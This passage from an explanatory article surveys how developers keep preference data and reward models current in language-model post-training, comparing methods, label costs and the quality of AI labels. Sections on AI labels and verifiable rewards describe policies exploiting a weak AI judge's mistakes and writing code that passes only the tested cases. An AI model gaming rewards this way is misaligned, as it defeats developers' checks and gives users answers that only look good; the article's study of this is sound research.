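The strongest evidence against a constant need for on-policy data comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without comparing the individual answers.

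The resulting policy matched the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3 started from the same base model, but its training data came from much stronger models, including GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues argue that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than its own. Moving away from the weaker answer and towards the better one could improve the policy, even if simply imitating the better answer could make it worse.

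In the earlier length example, pairs of 50- to 150-word answers would still help a policy that writes 170 words, even though the policy's own answers are better than both answers in every pair. The same pairs would harm the policy once its answers passed 200 words. Delta learning shows that one round of training can go well without on-policy pairs, but it doesn't show that a developer could repeat the process indefinitely with the same data.

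The result is hard to reconcile with Tang's experiments, in which pairs far from the starting policy gave poor results. Tang and colleagues used smaller models, a different loss and different tasks, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The size and consistency of the difference between the two answers in a pair may also matter more than whether the policy could have generated them.

Tülu 3 (2024) found that including answers from its own fine-tuned model gave better average results than using answers only from other models. But it sampled these answers before DPO began and didn't update them as the policy changed. A small amount of on-policy data at the start costs much less than repeated rounds of labelling, especially when another language model ranks the answers.

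Several open recipes from 2025 do without on-policy pairs for at least part of training. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 use pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. Generating these pairs takes only computing. Olmo 3's developers follow DPO with reinforcement learning, largely on tasks where a program can check the result, so the preference pairs only have to prepare the policy for that stage.

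Large developers were also giving DPO a smaller role by then. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta used light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, and then light DPO. Post-training now centres on reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and most of the improvement comes from rewards that don't depend on the preference pairs, so a fixed set of pairs is less of a problem.

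Checkable rewards help less with conversation, where people's preferences are the only standard. In 2025, Meta's social chat project was still collecting new labels and retraining its reward model for each version.

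## Can the reward signal be kept current more cheaply?

Developers can make upkeep much cheaper, but the cheapest methods rely less on what people prefer. In a simulation at Google DeepMind, fewer than 20,000 labels on fresh, carefully chosen answers worked as well as 200,000 labels on the starting policy's answers. AI labels cost at most a hundredth as much as human labels, but a policy can learn to exploit the AI judge. Some researchers update the reward model without new labels, which works only to the extent that the old labels already contain the needed information. Some tasks need no preference labels because a program can check the result.

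### Fewer labels on better-chosen answers

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* compares four methods by how much they improve a model per label. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. It answered up to 200,000 prompts, and a simulated labeller compared two answers to each. This labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

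| Method | Answers that the labeller compares | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy's | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Those of the policy from the previous period | Every 25,600 labels, from scratch |
| Online | The current policy's, paired at random | Every 64 labels, in small steps |
| Online with chosen pairs | The current policy's, where the reward model is least certain | Every 64 labels, in small steps |

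The periodic method resembles the rounds at Anthropic and Meta. As 200,000 labels come in, it trains eight reward models, each on all the labels collected so far, for a total of about 920,000 training examples. Retraining from scratch after every batch of 64 labels would mean training 3,125 reward models on a total of about 313 million examples. The online methods avoid this by taking one small step on each new batch.

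In each online step, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the labeller compares two of the answers to each prompt. The reward model learns from these 64 choices. The policy then learns from the same pairs and from the answers that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest. It also learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to 64 further prompts that have no labels, so the reward model applies what it learned from the labels to many more answers. The researchers also tried updating the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online method.

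Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. To prevent this, the researchers added a small positive constant ε to the training signal for each answer, which became

P(this answer beats the other) − 1/2 + ε.

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of beating the other. Without ε, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. With ε at 0.05, they are +0.25 and −0.15, so training raises the better answer by more than it lowers the worse one. This may work because it stops probability from shifting to answers that nobody has compared, as can happen with DPO.

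To choose pairs for labelling, the researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which made it less than 5% larger. Each network starts from different random weights and predicts the probability that one answer is better than the other for each of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 answers. The labeller receives the pair on which the predictions vary most. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero and the answers are probably about equally good. If half of them predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would show which half is right. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

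This reduces the waste Meta ran into with Llama 2-Chat, where more and more comparisons were near-ties. It can still miss errors that all the networks share, since they are built on the same large model.

With chosen pairs, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. At Lambert's estimate of $5.64 per label, 20,000 labels would cost about $113,000 and 200,000 would cost about $1.1 million. The paper also projects that a million labels on chosen pairs would match a billion offline labels, but this extrapolates the fitted curve for chosen pairs to five times as many labels as the researchers used, and the offline curve to 5,000 times as many.

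The saving was also measured against offline training, which companies such as Meta were not using. The periodic method did better than offline training, so a developer who already works in rounds would probably save less than 90% of its labels. The comparison at 20,000 labels favors the online methods, because the periodic method doesn't produce its first new policy until it has 25,600 labels.

The simulated labeller answers instantly, makes no careless mistakes and applies one fixed standard, and the same simulator judged the final policies. With human labellers, updating every 64 labels could bring back the problems that led OpenAI to give up continuous labelling in 2019. In Meta's busiest week of labelling for Llama 2-Chat, that schedule would have meant an update every 2.6 minutes, which leaves no time to catch a bad annotator. A developer could hold labels back for a day to check them,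 but the simulation did not include such delays.

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) uses fresh labels in a similar way but trains the policy with DPO. It periodically collects a few new labels on the current policy's answers and updates a reward model with them. The reward model then labels many more answers for DPO. In the paper's experiments, the reward model was updated with 1,000 to 4,000 new labels and produced 16,000 to 64,000 more.

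On a task that rewarded the policy for using certain words, D2PO needed 100 new labels to reach a score that took 300 when the policy learned only from the new labels. On arithmetic, its advantage was unclear. Programs that computed the true reward supplied the labels for both tasks. In a more realistic chat test with 500 labels from GPT-4, D2PO also did better than training on the labels alone, but its models showed no consistent advantage on AlpacaEval.

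Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward models' accuracy on the current policy's answers. The accuracy of the model trained on 50,000 old labels fell at times to about 50% on some tasks, no better than guessing. The regularly updated model stayed useful with far fewer labels. When they dropped the separate reward model and used the policy's own implicit reward to label its answers, training failed to converge on two of the four simple tasks. They suspect that the policy's labelling mistakes fed back into its later judgements.

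### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, who described staleness as covariate shift, also proposed a remedy that needs neither new labels nor new answers. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Ackermann and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

w = [now(chosen) · now(rejected)] / [start(chosen) · start(rejected)],

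where "now" and "start" are the probabilities of an answer under the current and starting policies. With enough data, this gives the reward model that labels on the current policy's answers would have produced.

However, the weights vary enormously, so a few pairs can dominate training and make the result erratic. In the earlier DPO example, the two log-probabilities changed by +4 and −6, so the pair's weight would be e^(−2), or about 0.14. If both had risen by 3, the weight would be e^6, or about 400.

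In the length example, suppose the policy has moved from answers of 50 to 150 words to answers of 100 to 200. Reweighting then counts only the old pairs in which both answers have 100 to 150 words, which is a quarter of them. This lowers the slope of the fitted line from 0.02 to 0.015, closer to the 0.01 that fresh labels would give. But once every new answer is longer than 150 words, no old pair counts, so reweighting can't reveal that quality falls after 200. With a real language model, the weights on old pairs never reach exactly zero, but in such a case a few unusual pairs would carry nearly all the weight.

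To keep the weights from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001 in their language model experiments. A weight of 400 becomes 1.006 and a weight of 0.14 becomes 0.998, so these two pairs would count almost equally.

The full method still beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all six combinations of model and task that they tried. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time when trained with PPO and 73.6% of the time when trained with the new method, averaged over three runs. The training labels and these win rates both came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

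It is unclear how much of this came from the reweighted labels, because each time the method retrains the reward model, it also resets the value model and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one. The researchers tested these two changes separately, with one run each.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value model | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
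| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points, without any change to the reward model. Everything else accounts for about four points, and results in the main experiment varied by two or three points from run to run. Weakening PPO's KL penalty from the start did not match the full method, so the gain doesn't come simply from letting the policy move further.

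### Learning from answers that nobody has labelled

Other methods use the current policy's answers without needing anyone to judge them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces one called DIAL. It adds a second output to the reward model, a critic trained to tell the old labelled answers from the new unlabelled ones. The reward model learns to rank the labelled pairs correctly while representing old and new answers so similarly that the critic can't separate them. If this works, whatever distinguishes good answers from bad among the old ones should also do so among the new.

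They repeated this after every pass of PPO on prompts that sound dangerous, only some of which the policy should refuse. Averaged over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a frozen reward model and did better on held-out prompts. Refusal is an easy test, however, because refusals probably look much the same whichever policy writes them.

DIAL's other results suggest that the approach works better when the standard of quality stays much the same. The researchers trained a reward model on English preferences and adapted it to unlabelled Korean, Thai and Chinese text. Translation changes the wording but leaves the standard mostly unchanged, and the model's average accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, matching reward models trained on labels in those languages. The method helped less when they moved from short fragments of student arguments to whole essays, whose quality depends on more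 than the quality of their fragments. The correlation with human scores rose only from 0.52 to 0.58, while a reward model trained with labelled essays reached 0.86.

Wu and Choudhury warn that the reward model can also match old and new answers in the wrong way. In the length example, it could pair the longest new answers with the longest old ones. The critic could then no longer separate the two sets, and the reward model would keep scoring longer answers higher even though people had begun to prefer shorter ones. Wu and Choudhury also note that training against a critic can be unstable.

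Two methods from 2024 tried to derive a substitute for labels from the new answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) describes RLP, which samples ten answers to each prompt and groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, RLP treats an answer from that group as better than one from outside it. It adds these pairs to the human labels, retrains the reward model and trains a new policy.

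The artificial preferences agreed with a simulated annotator only 59% of the time. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to an older OpenAI model on 57.4% of 805 instructions, compared with 55.1% for PPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of RLP, it did worse than PPO in three of four settings.

RLP also discards many of the prompts for which preferences matter most. It kept a request to explain why the sky is blue because most of the answers agreed, but discarded a request for a five-word sentence about the writer's day because the answers differed. People may still prefer one of those sentences to another, but agreement among the policy's answers can't show which.

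*MetaRM* observes that a frozen reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt move closer together as the policy changes. So before each ordinary training step, its method shifts the reward model's parameters in the direction that would spread these scores out, then computes the usual loss on the old labelled pairs using the shifted parameters. In effect, old pairs count for more if learning from them also helps to separate the new answers.

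The researchers repeated this for several rounds without new labels. Human judges compared each round's policy with the starting one on 100 prompts per task. The table shows how often they preferred the new policy.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 69% |

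Win rates peaked in the third or fourth round and then fell. On the dialogue tasks the reward was still rising in the fourth round, so a developer would need GPT-4 or human judges to know when to stop. Those checks take far fewer judgements than relabelling.

Unlabelled answers show what the policy now writes but not what people think of it. For example, a million unlabelled 300-word answers won't show whether people would have preferred shorter ones. Each of these methods uses an assumption in place of the missing preference data.

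| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Reweighting | Old pairs that the current policy might have written are the best guide to its answers |
| DIAL | The same features separate good from bad among old and new answers |
| RLP | The policy's most common answer is better than a rarer one |
| MetaRM | A good reward model gives different answers clearly different scores |

A developer can probably train for longer before buying new labels if the assumption holds. If it doesn't, the reward model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, and the developer could detect this only by collecting new labels.

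### What AI labels cost

AI labels add new judgements cheaply. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a language model could compare two short summaries for $0.06, about a tenth of their estimate for a person. Singhal and colleagues paid $60 for 500 comparisons by GPT-4, or $0.12 each. By 2026, according to Lambert, an AI label cost less than $0.01, while a human label cost from about $1 to more than $10.

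The 1.4 million comparisons behind Llama 2-Chat would cost about $14,000 at $0.01 each, instead of the $8 million Lambert estimates. On the assumptions used earlier, retraining the reward models and training four more policies would add about $100,000. Computing would then cost more than the labels, and most of the staff who manage annotators would no longer be needed for that work.

AI labels can still be expensive if a developer uses a top model to produce many of them. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes a method much like iterative DPO, with GPT-4 scoring the answers. In an experiment with 600,000 prompts, GPT-4's scoring cost about $34,000 in each of six rounds, or $204,000 in total. Training took 12 to 24 hours per round on 16 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is less than $800 per round, so labelling cost at least 40 times as much as training.

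The time saved may matter as much as the money. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes a smaller run of the same method, with about 64,000 prompts over three rounds. The run used about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, half to write reference answers and half to rate the policy's answers. Sampling, rating and training together took 11 to 14 hours per round on four GPUs. By comparison, Anthropic and Meta needed about a week to collect each batch of human labels.

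### How good AI labels are

In early comparisons, AI labels worked about as well as human ones. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that human raters judged policies trained on AI labels to be comparable to those trained on human labels, or better. Training on AI labels also improved on supervised fine-tuning when the labelling model was no larger than the policy. But combining both kinds of label was no better than using human labels alone. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on both won 48% of comparisons against the one trained only on human labels, and 46% after correcting for length.

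Lambert describes human labels as noisy but with little bias, and AI labels as consistent but biased. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, and an AI judge always picks the long one. Out of 1,000 human labels, 400 would be for the long answer, but a reward model trained on them would still learn to favour the short one. A reward model trained on 1,000 of the AI judge's labels would learn to favour the long one, and buying another 1,000 would not correct this.

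Fresh AI labels correct a reward model that no longer matches the AI judge on the current policy's answers, but they can't correct the judge's own errors. A policy trained against the same judge for long enough will learn to produce answers that the judge overrates.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and an AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The researchers trained policies against a weak judge and used a panel of three stronger models only to check the results. The training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off, and the policies increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes. The same thing happened on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions.

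A stronger judge would fix only some of this, because an answer can also meet every criterion in a rubric and still be poor if the rubric left something out. A rubric written before training may miss faults that appear only as the policy changes, much as a reward model goes stale. Revising the rubric is far cheaper than buying thousands of comparisons, but someone has to notice the new fault first.

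*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge but changes the scoring criteria during training. The researchers add a criterion every 100 training steps. The newest gets half the weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria, each older one counts for 12.5%. This is meant to shift the emphasis before the policy over-optimises for any single criterion.

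Another option is to update the judge itself. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2 (2025), a model that acts as its own critic by using a set of rubrics to compare its answers. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept training the critic on the current policy's answers to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. The updated critic then judged answers to writing and other tasks that have no such check.

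This needs no new human labels, and the checked results give the critic outside information that the self-judging policies in D2PO lacked. But these results measure correctness, and a critic that gets better at spotting errors in a proof may not get better at judging whether a joke is funny.

### Rewards that need no preference model

For some tasks, developers don't need a judge, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against a set of tests. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes such rewards as highly effective in mathematics and programming. Because the rule is fixed, they don't go stale, but the policy can still game them. It might reach the right number by faulty reasoning, or write code that handles only the cases in the tests. Developers therefore still have to improve the checks, and supply harder problems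 as the policy improves, but they don't have to ask people which of two answers they prefer.

### What still needed preference labels in 2026

By 2026, developers used rubrics for many tasks that are harder to check than mathematics but less subjective than matters of taste, including factual accuracy, scientific reasoning, following detailed instructions and writing research reports. Preference labels remained useful mainly where a good answer is hard to define in advance, as with tone, humour, personality and creative writing. Meta's social chat model is an example of where they remained useful.

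An AI judge could provide many of these labels, and Lambert advises teams that are starting out to try that first. He adds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as an important competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI labels do about as well. Human labels may give finer control over a product or a model's personality, but he notes that nobody has studied this properly.

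Some developers combine human and AI feedback. NVIDIA has trained several of its Nemotron models on a mixture of human preferences from Scale AI and feedback from language models. Other researchers send the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to an AI judge. If a tenth of the labels come from people at $5 each and the rest cost $0.01 each, the average label costs about $0.51, and human labels account for nearly all of that.
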